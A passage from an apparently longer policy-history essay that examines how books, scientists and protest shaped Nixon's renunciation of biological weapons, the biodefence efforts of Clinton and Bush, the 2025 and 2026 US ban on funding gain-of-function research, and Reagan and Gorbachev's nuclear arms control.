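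The policy review began at the Pentagon. In a memo to Kissinger, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended that the National Security Council, where the president discusses security with his senior officials, review the chemical and biological programmes immediately. The memo is the first item in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a U.S. State Department list of official documents. Kissinger passed the idea on, and the order for the review is dated 28 May 1969.

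Laird had good reason to want a review, because Congress and the public were angry about chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near a site in Utah where the army was testing nerve agent. In 1969 Congress learned of a plan to carry old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. According to the National Security Archive, the administration felt an urgent need to answer this criticism. Much of the protest was about chemicals, but it led to a review of biological weapons as well.

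Officials also had practical reasons to doubt biological weapons. An infected soldier can keep fighting for days before falling ill, wind and sunlight make the dose hard to predict, and a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because biological weapons are cheap, a rich nuclear power stands to gain more than most countries if everyone gives them up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, still wanted to keep some capability, but according to the Nixon Foundation, the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

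Nixon said publicly that the effects of biological weapons would be hard to predict or control, and that they might start worldwide epidemics and damage the health of future generations. Aird hoped to promote concern for future generations, among other values. However, Nixon gave up little that his government wanted to keep. He promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile for retaliation, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. If moral horror had driven the decision, he would probably have restricted those too.

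Doubts about the weapons' usefulness don't fully explain the decision either. Nixon could have cut the programme quietly, as governments often do with weapons they no longer want. By renouncing it in public, he also gained credit at home and abroad during an unpopular war. Most likely, he had little to lose by giving up weapons of limited use, and the protests made doing so attractive. Meselson had access to Kissinger before the decision, so his influence passes the hoop test, but his studies dealt with risk and usefulness, so they would have changed beliefs rather than values. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, but this is only weak evidence against a change of heart, since memoirs leave out a great deal.

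Meselson may have had more influence on the ban on toxins. After November, officials still had to decide whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons, a question that had attracted much less protest. In January 1970 he circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?", and Nixon banned toxins the following month. The timing is consistent with Meselson having influenced the decision, but officials might have reached the same conclusion without him.

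Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992.

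The American renunciation of biological weapons has lasted more than half a century, helped by the Biological Weapons Convention and the destruction of the US stockpile. Its effect on the danger during the first twenty years is less clear. The United States no longer had weapons that could leak or be stolen, and it set an example that most countries followed. But the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for building more weapons.

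### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a terrorist who attacks New York with an engineered virus, and on 10 April 1998 he led a White House discussion on genetic engineering and biological weapons. According to the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), the guests included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had warned about biological weapons since the 1960s, and Craig Venter, a leading genome researcher. The health secretary and the national security adviser attended, and the defence secretary and attorney general came for part of it. Clinton's spokesman said that much of the discussion was classified and that Clinton thought it very important to be fully briefed on the dangers of genetic engineering (account reproduced by the Federation of American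 Scientists, 1998).

Within two months, on 8 June, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million to deter and respond to biological and chemical terrorism (White House, *President Requests Additional Funding for Protection Against Biological and Chemical Terrorism*, 1998). In January 1999 he proposed spending $2.8 billion in the next budget year on defence against cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The part for chemical and biological weapons was twice what it had been two years before, according to a briefing kept by the American Presidency Project. The health department was to get an extra $43.4 million for research and development, including $30 million for research on new vaccines against diseases such as smallpox and anthrax. The government also began a national stockpile of medicines to send to states after an attack.

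Clinton explained his interest to two *New York Times* reporters on 21 January 1999 (*Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). He began with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks on American embassies in Africa. He said he had also worried since taking office about what would happen to Soviet weapons and the scientists who had made them. He then mentioned novels, saying that *The Cobra Event* had impressed him because Preston's description of his sources seemed credible, and added that he had consulted genome researchers and other experts.

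Much of this work started before the novel came out. In 1996 Clinton issued a directive to improve the monitoring of infectious disease, and Congress passed a law to help cities prepare for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In his State of the Union address in January 1998, Clinton called for a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. The White House's *Preparedness for a Biological Weapons Attack* (1998) mentions that a confrontation with Iraq that winter had also made officials worry about attacks on American troops. Clinton told the reporters that Sandy Berger, his national security adviser, had teased him that nobody else in the White House had thought about the subject when he began talking about it six years earlier. Clinton's account of his own foresight is weak evidence, but the directive and the law confirm that the government was already working on the problem.

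The subject of the April meeting is better evidence for the novel's influence. Preston's plot depends on an engineered virus, and none of the attacks on Clinton's list involved one. But Clinton's interest could also have come from Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a senior official at Biopreparat. In February 1998 Alibek began telling the American press about the Soviet programme, including its work on altered pathogens. Most plausibly, the book made Clinton curious about genetic engineering and helped bring the scientists to the White House, while his staff and earlier events shaped the spending.

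Some specialists thought the government was exaggerating the threat. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, complained in 1999 that threat assessments were based on imagined enemies and worst cases. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's defence laboratory at Fort Detrick, once the centre of the weapons programme that Nixon had closed. The suspect died before trial, and a scientific panel later judged that the genetic evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got both the expertise and the anthrax from research meant to protect the country.

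Clinton's stockpile lasted through three changes of president. The government sent supplies from it to New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became the Strategic National Stockpile in 2003. But the government distributed a large share of its N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not fully replace them, so hospitals ran short in 2020.

### Bush and *The Great Influenza*

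George W. Bush's interest in pandemics is easier to connect to a book. According to Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, he began reading John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, while on holiday at his Texas ranch in the summer of 2005. Back in Washington, he gave it to his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, who remembers him saying, "Look, this happens every 100 years. We need a national strategy."

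Townsend was recalling a conversation from 15 years earlier, and one detail looks wrong. Bush supposedly had an advance copy of a new book, but the hardback had been on sale since early 2004, so he may have had a proof of the paperback. Reporting from the time supports the main point. Time's *Bush v Bird Flu* describes Bush recommending Barry's book at a news conference while critics were attacking his response to Hurricane Katrina, which struck at the end of August 2005.

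On 1 November Bush announced a pandemic strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, including about $5 billion for vaccines and drugs, according to *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service. Bush's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives Requesting Funds* (2005) gave three goals: to contain outbreaks early, to stockpile vaccines and drugs while speeding up the development of new vaccines, and to prepare federal, state and local authorities. He also wanted to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits. On 2 November Barry testified at a Senate hearing, along with the health secretary and the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (U.S. Senate, *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, 2005). Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June.

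Bush would probably have produced some plan without the book. H5N1, a bird flu virus that killed many of the people it infected, had been spreading through Asia since 2003, and the World Health Organization was urging governments to prepare. The American health department had already published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004. In March 2005 the British government announced that it would buy 14.6 million courses of the antiviral drug Tamiflu, a decision nobody has attributed to a book the prime minister read. Bush was also willing to spend heavily on biological defence. In July 2004 he had signed Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks.

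Katrina gave Bush another reason to act. After the government's slow response, being unprepared for a second disaster would have been politically ruinous. If Townsend has the order right, Bush asked for a strategy around the time of the hurricane or just before it, so Katrina may have influenced the size and speed of the plan more than the first request. Plausibly, bird flu and the health department are why there was a plan, the book is why the president took a personal interest, and the book and Katrina together explain the $7.1 billion. Testing this would require internal budget papers that show how the figure grew.

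More of Bush's programme survived than of Clinton's. Congress passed the legal protection for manufacturers in December 2005, and the Trump administration used it for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments in 2020. A 2006 law created BARDA, an agency that pays companies to develop medicines that would otherwise be unprofitable, and BARDA financed much of the American vaccine effort in 2020. In 2007 federal officials published guidance on closing schools and keeping people apart during a pandemic, which later officials could adapt.

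Other parts lasted less well. The 2005 plan focused on influenza, and flu drugs don't work against coronaviruses. White House offices were also less durable than laws, because a new president can quickly close an office on his own but needs Congress to repeal a law. Barack Obama's administration created a separate National Security Council office for pandemics after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and Donald Trump's dissolved it in 2018 and moved most of its staff to other teams.

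### Pathogen research and synthetic DNA since 2025

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. It also gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it eight days later. The NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, called it the first explicit federal ban on such research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

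The ban covers research that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the outcome "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, helping it evade immunity or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, also counts.

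| Type of research | Rule on federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Banned |
| Might potentially produce one of the seven outcomes | Allowed if an independent federal board finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function |
| Conducted in a "country of concern", or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after officials assess the threat and local oversight |
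| Computer modelling alone | Allowed, unless a person or institution of concern takes part |

Researchers have to declare in writing whether their work falls into the first two categories. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say the work falls into neither. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work of this kind, although institutions that receive federal money have to report it every year. The government would need a new law to ban it. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described such a ban as a matter for future legislation.

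At first, the suspension matters more to working scientists than the new policy does. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (28 July 2026) keeps the projects NIH paused in 2025 on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The suspension ends only once the government has set up the review board and agencies have issued their guidance. The deadline for the board is 18 October 2026. The deadline for the guidance is 17 November 2026 in one part of the policy and mid-January 2027 in another.

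The same document replaces the main federal policies on oversight of dangerous pathogen research from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The NIH has also proposed laboratory safety rules that would cover all biological hazards instead of only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. It invited comments on the draft, NIH (2026), until 19 October.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want stricter control dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes him and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Forty projects from 2025 were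 still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A researcher who breeds drug-resistant tuberculosis to test a new antibiotic produces one of the seven outcomes. Whether she breaks the ban depends on how officials judge the consequences, and under a footnote they must also weigh possible medical benefits.

Somebody could also make a dangerous pathogen by ordering synthetic DNA and assembling it. DNA sellers can reduce this risk by comparing orders with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who their customers are. The 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 federal rules on this screening, but they missed that deadline too. By November 2026 the government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's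 *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 contributed a good deal to this. Some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Trump has favoured the laboratory theory since April 2020. In April 2025, less than three weeks before he signed the order, the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page arguing for that theory. The ban on funding research in China is consistent with this belief.

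A rough comparison of Trump's two terms points the same way. In December 2017, during his first year in office, the NIH lifted a three-year pause on funding research that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2025 he suspended such research across the government. The most obvious change between the two decisions was the pandemic, but he also had different advisers in his second term, and he may have had nothing to do with the 2017 decision.

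But officials had worried about this research long before COVID-19. Obama's administration began the earlier pause in 2014 after accidents in federal laboratories and a fierce argument over experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. Joe Biden's administration wrote the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed his order. So scientists faced tighter oversight whoever was president. The dispute over COVID-19 probably explains why Trump chose a ban over closer review, focused on China, and acted so early in his term. The policy itself does not mention COVID-19, and its case for caution does not depend on where that virus came from.

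### What the presidents came to care about or believe

Clinton told the reporters that a terrorist group was "highly likely" to use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within a few years. He also said that thinking 5, 10 or 15 years ahead was part of a president's job. His belief about the threat seems to have grown stronger in office, but nothing suggests that Preston or Lederberg led him to value thinking ahead. He gave the interview within a year of the White House meeting, so it is fairly good evidence of what he believed, though people often misjudge what persuaded them.

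Bush's remark to Townsend also implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year, the same figure Shulman and Thornley use. He had just over three years left in office when he asked for the $7.1 billion, so by his own estimate the chance of a pandemic in that time was only about 3 per cent. He asked anyway, which suggests either some concern for people his successors would govern or fear of being blamed for a second Katrina. If it was concern, the book may have strengthened it, but he had already shown signs of it when he signed Project BioShield the year before.

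The documents suggest that Nixon believed the weapons were of little use, and the phrase about future generations is the only sign of anything more. Trump's belief in a laboratory leak is well documented, but he formed it during a pandemic that was damaging his presidency, and blaming China suited him politically, so the belief would be hard to credit to anyone who set out to persuade him.

There is no clear evidence that any of these presidents adopted a new value. Clinton and Bush also played a part in their own persuasion, since Clinton invited the scientists and Bush chose to read a 500-page history on holiday. Historians remember these two books because policies followed. Nobody has counted the alarming books that presidents read and did nothing about, so these cases don't show how often such a book leads to action.

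## Reagan, Gorbachev and nuclear weapons, 1983 to 1987

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are the usual example of leaders whose convictions lowered a catastrophic risk. In December 1987 they agreed to destroy all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Historians have better evidence about them than about Bush or Clinton, because Reagan kept a diary and parts of the Soviet archives opened after 1991. Reagan already dreaded nuclear war when he took office, though he later changed his mind about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Gorbachev adopted several proposals that scientists had made to him, and at least one of his decisions is hard to explain without their advice.

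### Reagan in the autumn of 1983

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to use weapons in space to shoot down missiles. Critics called it Star Wars. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. NATO was about to put new American missiles in Western Europe that could hit Soviet targets within minutes.

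On 10 October Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet nuclear weapons destroy Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that day that it "left me greatly depressed", but he concluded that America had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. By 18 November, two days before about 100 million Americans watched the broadcast, he was calling the film propaganda. George Shultz, his secretary of state, was due to appear on the same channel afterwards, and Reagan wrote in his diary that day that the administration would say the film showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

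Also on 18 November, the defence secretary and the country's most senior general briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience". He had asked for this work in October 1981, so his interest predated the film by at least two years. According to *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018), Reagan was appalled that he might have only six minutes to decide whether to "unleash Armageddon".

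In the same diary entry, Reagan expressed the newer idea that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. On 16 January 1984 he called for dialogue in a televised speech and stressed what the two countries had in common.

### Whether Moscow feared an attack

A week before that diary entry, NATO had finished Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded from secret files and more than 75 interviews that the exercise had "genuinely worried" the Soviets. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's report after a 12-year effort to have it declassified. The report describes helicopters carrying Soviet nuclear weapons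 to the units that would fire them, and a halt to all Warsaw Pact flights except intelligence missions. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, chose not to raise his forces' alert level in response, and the board thought this prevented a dangerous escalation.

Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike. On 15 November 1983 the Politburo, the small group that governed the country, held its first meeting since NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise and discussed only domestic matters. Gorbachev, a member, later said the exercise had never come to his attention. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin, but his bodyguards reported no emergency visits to his bedside. The KGB was still developing its project for detecting a surprise attack, and officials did not settle the project's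 list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

Both accounts may be largely right, because commanders in Central Europe could have prepared for an attack that the Politburo never discussed. Perroots reported in 1989 that one Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025) republished his report after the State Department deleted it from an official history.

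To explain Reagan's behaviour, however, we need to know what he had heard and when. The CIA director's memo on the Soviet alert, which Reagan found "really scary", is dated 19 June 1984, five months after his speech, so it cannot have caused the speech. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled that throughout 1983 he passed on warnings about Soviet fear from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. He also recalled that Reagan thought the fear was either irrational or faked, and that America should ignore it in either case. Reagan's diary contradicts this, and it is better evidence than McFarlane's memory because Reagan wrote it at the time. It shows that by mid-November 1983 he believed the fear was real, though the entry does not mention the exercise.

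### Whether Reagan changed course

Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal*, argues that Reagan began seeking better relations fifteen months before Gorbachev took office. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* describes two speeches she compares. On 31 October 1983 the deputy secretary of state called the Soviet Union the greatest possible threat to security, and less than three months later Reagan spoke of common interests. She attributes the change to his growing fear that confrontation could cause an accidental nuclear war. If she is right, the shock of that autumn changed American policy before Moscow had made any concessions.

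Comparing two speeches by different men is a poor way to measure a change in either of them. Reagan had also said many of the same things earlier. In April 1982 he began declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* Even his "evil empire" speech called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. In March 1983 Shultz sent him a memo proposing much the same approach to Moscow that senior officials agreed on that November.

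Protest also gave Reagan an incentive to be more conciliatory. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. In October 1983, as huge crowds protested in Europe, he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, "maybe I should go see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons". He said this before Able Archer and the briefing on the war plan. For *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner interviewed officials from the period and concluded that the administration listened to the movement's criticism. Reagan also faced an election in November 1984, and a peaceful speech that January could help him.

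Reagan pushed hardest for arms cuts in his second term, when he could not run again and most of his advisers distrusted Gorbachev, which suggests that winning votes was not his main reason. He may have been thinking about his place in history or, after late 1986, about repairing the damage from the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales. Still, a long-held dislike of nuclear weapons explains his persistence better than a conversion in 1983 does.

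Reagan's new belief about Soviet fear affected how he pursued that aim. Leffler quotes him telling his advisers that they must not make Gorbachev "eat crow" and should not talk of winners and losers. *The Day After* and the briefing may have made the danger feel more urgent, but Reagan's diary shows that the film did not change his policy.

### How scientists reached Gorbachev

Soviet scientists had been discussing nuclear weapons with Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. Physicians had a more direct route to power because one of them, the cardiologist Evgeny Chazov, treated Soviet leaders. In 1980, he and the American cardiologist Bernard Lown helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigned for an end to nuclear testing and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

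*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to study these movements. It concludes that they sometimes played a crucial role by supplying information and ideas to a closed society and encouraging moderate policies over hard-line ones. In a later lecture, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Evangelista added that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. After working in the Soviet archives, he said in 1994 that they held less than he had hoped (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Much of the account therefore relies on the testimony of participants, who had reason to think their efforts mattered.

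Evgeny Velikhov was the best placed of them. He was a physicist who had developed powerful lasers and helped the Soviet government assess proposals for missile defence. In 1983 he set up a committee of Soviet scientists to work with American counterparts. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a first-hand account. Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's deputy, led studies that advised against copying SDI because cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In December 1984 the Communist Party asked Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, then a rising politician, on a trip to Britain. The two men knew each other by the time Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, and Velikhov became a close adviser.

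Velikhov also brought research on nuclear winter into the debate. In this theory, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, so a country that launched a nuclear attack could starve even if nobody fired back. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts that he and three colleagues testified about it at a US Senate forum. The theory gave leaders a selfish reason for restraint, but it is hard to connect to any particular decision because Gorbachev already had plenty of reasons to avoid a nuclear war.

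Gorbachev's first initiative on nuclear weapons was to stop Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In a review of *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001), who had helped lead the physicians' organisation, credits the scientists and physicians with part of this decision and says the idea did not come from the Soviet ministries. The timing is consistent with this, but Nikita Khrushchev had tried a pause in 1958, so Gorbachev did not need a scientist to suggest one. A pause was also good publicity, and American officials complained that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and would lose little by pausing. Reagan refused to join, but Gorbachev extended the pause several times and did not allow tests again until February 1987.

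### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The scientists' influence is clearest in the monitoring of nuclear tests. The Reagan administration had suggested that the Soviets might be testing small weapons in secret. In October 1985 Velikhov met Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested inviting outsiders to check. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with Velikhov to set up monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

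Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, report Velikhov's account that when Gorbachev took the plan to the Politburo, hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities. Gorbachev then suggested to Velikhov that they drop it, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is second-hand and flattering, and von Hippel and colleagues add that Velikhov had sought government approval before he signed the agreement. But if it is roughly accurate, the monitoring went ahead because a trusted adviser had acted before anyone could stop him, and Gorbachev then let it stand.

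The Americans took their first recordings to a conference in Moscow that July, where von Hippel explained to Gorbachev how seismologists could pick out a small test hidden by an earthquake. Gorbachev was reserved. The effect was greater in Washington, where the House of Representatives voted in August to stop all but the smallest tests if the Soviets did the same. The Senate agreed six years later.

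| What scientists and other advisers asked for | What Gorbachev did |
|---|---|
| Stop nuclear tests | Paused them from August 1985 to February 1987 |
| Let foreigners monitor the test site | Allowed it from July 1986 |
| Do not copy SDI | Did not build a Soviet version |
| Cut missiles even if SDI continues | Refused until February 1987, then agreed for medium-range missiles |
| Cut nuclear arsenals by 90 per cent | Signed a 1991 treaty cutting long-range warheads by about half |
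| Reduce tanks and other forces in Europe to equal, lower levels | Announced a cut of 5,000 tanks in December 1988 |

Some of these requests matched what Soviet officials already wanted. In October 1987, von Hippel and three European analysts wrote to Gorbachev about forces in Europe, and he replied that their proposal was "very close to our understanding of the problem". Soviet analysts had been making similar arguments, so the letter may only have encouraged him.

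### Reykjavik and the 1987 treaty

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. On 26 April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and on 14 May he extended the Soviet pause in nuclear testing in a televised speech about the accident. Chernobyl cannot explain the original pause or the abolition plan, because both came before it. The accident may have made him more determined, and it showed everyone in the Politburo what radiation could do.

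On 11 and 12 October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear weapons. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, thought "they were in fairyland". The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on limits to SDI and Reagan refused. Both men wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, but this shared value was not enough to produce a deal because they disagreed about what SDI would do. Reagan believed it would make abolition safe, while Gorbachev thought it could give America an advantage.

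American scientists had already suggested a way round this. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, told Soviet colleagues in Moscow that if both sides disarmed, Congress would lose interest in paying for SDI. Gorbachev did not act on this advice at Reykjavik eighteen months later. On 11 February 1987 Stone and von Hippel discussed the idea in Moscow with Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile. The KGB had bugged Sakharov's flat and sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages in it, mostly facts about the balance of forces. Three days after the conversation Sakharov publicly urged the government to ignore SDI, and on 28 February Gorbachev offered a separate deal on medium-range missiles.

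The transcript is strong evidence that the argument reached Gorbachev, and the concession came soon after. But von Hippel and Kurokawa acknowledge that others had been giving him the same advice in private. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest political advisers, did so in a memo on 25 February. Gorbachev had also just learned at Reykjavik that holding out for limits on SDI would get him nothing. Sakharov may have made the concession easier to defend, but Gorbachev would quite possibly have made it that year without him.

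Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. By mid-1991 their countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The treaty did not require them to destroy the warheads, because the American government thought checking this would be too intrusive. The treaty probably still reduced the danger of a hasty war, because it removed the fast American missiles from Europe. According to a CIA report obtained by the National Security Archive, those missiles had given Moscow a further incentive to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

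### Money, military pressure and a younger leader

The Soviet economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the armed forces. This helps explain why he wanted an agreement, but it does not explain the timing well, since the economy had been falling further behind America's since the 1970s. The need to save money also explains cutting thousands of tanks, which saves a great deal, better than it explains pausing nuclear tests, which saves little, or giving up missiles the Soviet Union had already paid for.

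Some historians think Reagan's military build-up forced Gorbachev to make concessions. Gorbachev said in 1999 that SDI had not frightened him, because his experts thought it unworkable and knew how to counter it. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev thought American military pressure had perhaps played "no role whatsoever". Neither man was likely to admit giving in, and Leffler, who largely believes them, concedes that many other Soviet officials said the opposite. Gorbachev's behaviour at Reykjavik also suggests SDI worried him more than he later claimed.

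Military pressure explains the INF Treaty better than it explains anything else Gorbachev did. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, when America had none in Europe to give up, and the Soviets refused. After the American missiles arrived, Moscow had something to gain from the same deal. However, Andropov faced the same missiles in November 1983 and walked out of the talks, so the pressure alone did not determine how Soviet leaders responded.

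Gorbachev's age and outlook also made a difference. He was 54 when he succeeded Konstantin Chernenko, who died at 73, and he replaced the veteran foreign minister with Eduard Shevardnadze, a reformer. But the effect of a new leader overlaps with the effect of persuasion, because a new leader chooses whom to listen to. Velikhov had influence because Gorbachev chose to listen to him. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that a convincing explanation must include both the leaders and the wider economic and social forces.

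Gorbachev's decision to let American seismologists into Kazakhstan would be very surprising if persuasion had not mattered at all. Their presence saved no money, America had offered nothing in return, and Politburo hardliners objected. Every account traces the plan to Velikhov and his American contacts, which makes it less likely that Gorbachev thought of inviting foreigners himself to embarrass Reagan. The INF Treaty is much easier to explain without the scientists' influence, because Gorbachev had economic and military reasons to sign it.

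The scientists mostly changed Gorbachev's beliefs about facts rather than his values. They told him that SDI would not work, that seismologists could detect small nuclear tests and that Congress might respond to Soviet openness. He probably wanted to avoid nuclear war before he met any of them, as his predecessors did. Andropov had told an American visitor in 1983 that war could come "through miscalculation".

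### What each leader needed from the other

Both leaders were already inclined to listen. Von Hippel's arguments for a test ban reached Gorbachev through Velikhov, whom he trusted. Reagan's government ignored the same arguments because it wanted to develop new weapons. Velikhov's standing mattered as much as his message. He had worked on the relevant technology, belonged to the Soviet scientific elite and was hard to dismiss as a foreign campaigner. Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had similar authority on weapons despite being a dissident.

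Each leader also needed a partner who was able and willing to agree. Reagan's speech in January 1984 produced no agreement while Andropov and then Chernenko were dying, and Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing produced none because Reagan would not join it. Both were willing to make a deal on medium-range missiles. Reagan's reputation as an anticommunist helped him win support at home, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Gorbachev believed that a deal with Reagan would last. Nixon did not need a partner when he gave up biological weapons in 1969, because his government hardly wanted them. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing is closer to the 1987 case than to Nixon's, since each government may fear that restraint would let the other get ahead.

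Persuading one leader would therefore have achieved much less in 1983 than in 1987. If, for illustration, two leaders each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being willing and able to sign, the chance that both would be at the same time would be 4 per cent. Raising one leader's chance to 60 per cent would increase that to 12 per cent. In reality, the two leaders' chances were not fully independent, because Reagan's sincerity reassured Gorbachev, and Gorbachev's concessions made it easier for Reagan to ignore his sceptical advisers.

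### Arms control since 1987

The INF Treaty lasted longer than either leader's time in office. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021.

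The ban on testing has held up better, although it has never had full legal force. In October 1992 Congress forced a halt to American tests, and in 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Von Hippel and colleagues note that nine countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, including the United States, have not done so. They say every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied since 1998. Both Trump administrations accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but von Hippel and colleagues say the administrations offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China.

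The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. Most of the reduction came after the Soviet Union began to collapse, so Reagan and Gorbachev's convictions can explain only part of it. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the total has probably risen by a few hundred in the past three years because China is expanding its arsenal.

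## Briefing British politicians on extinction risk from AI

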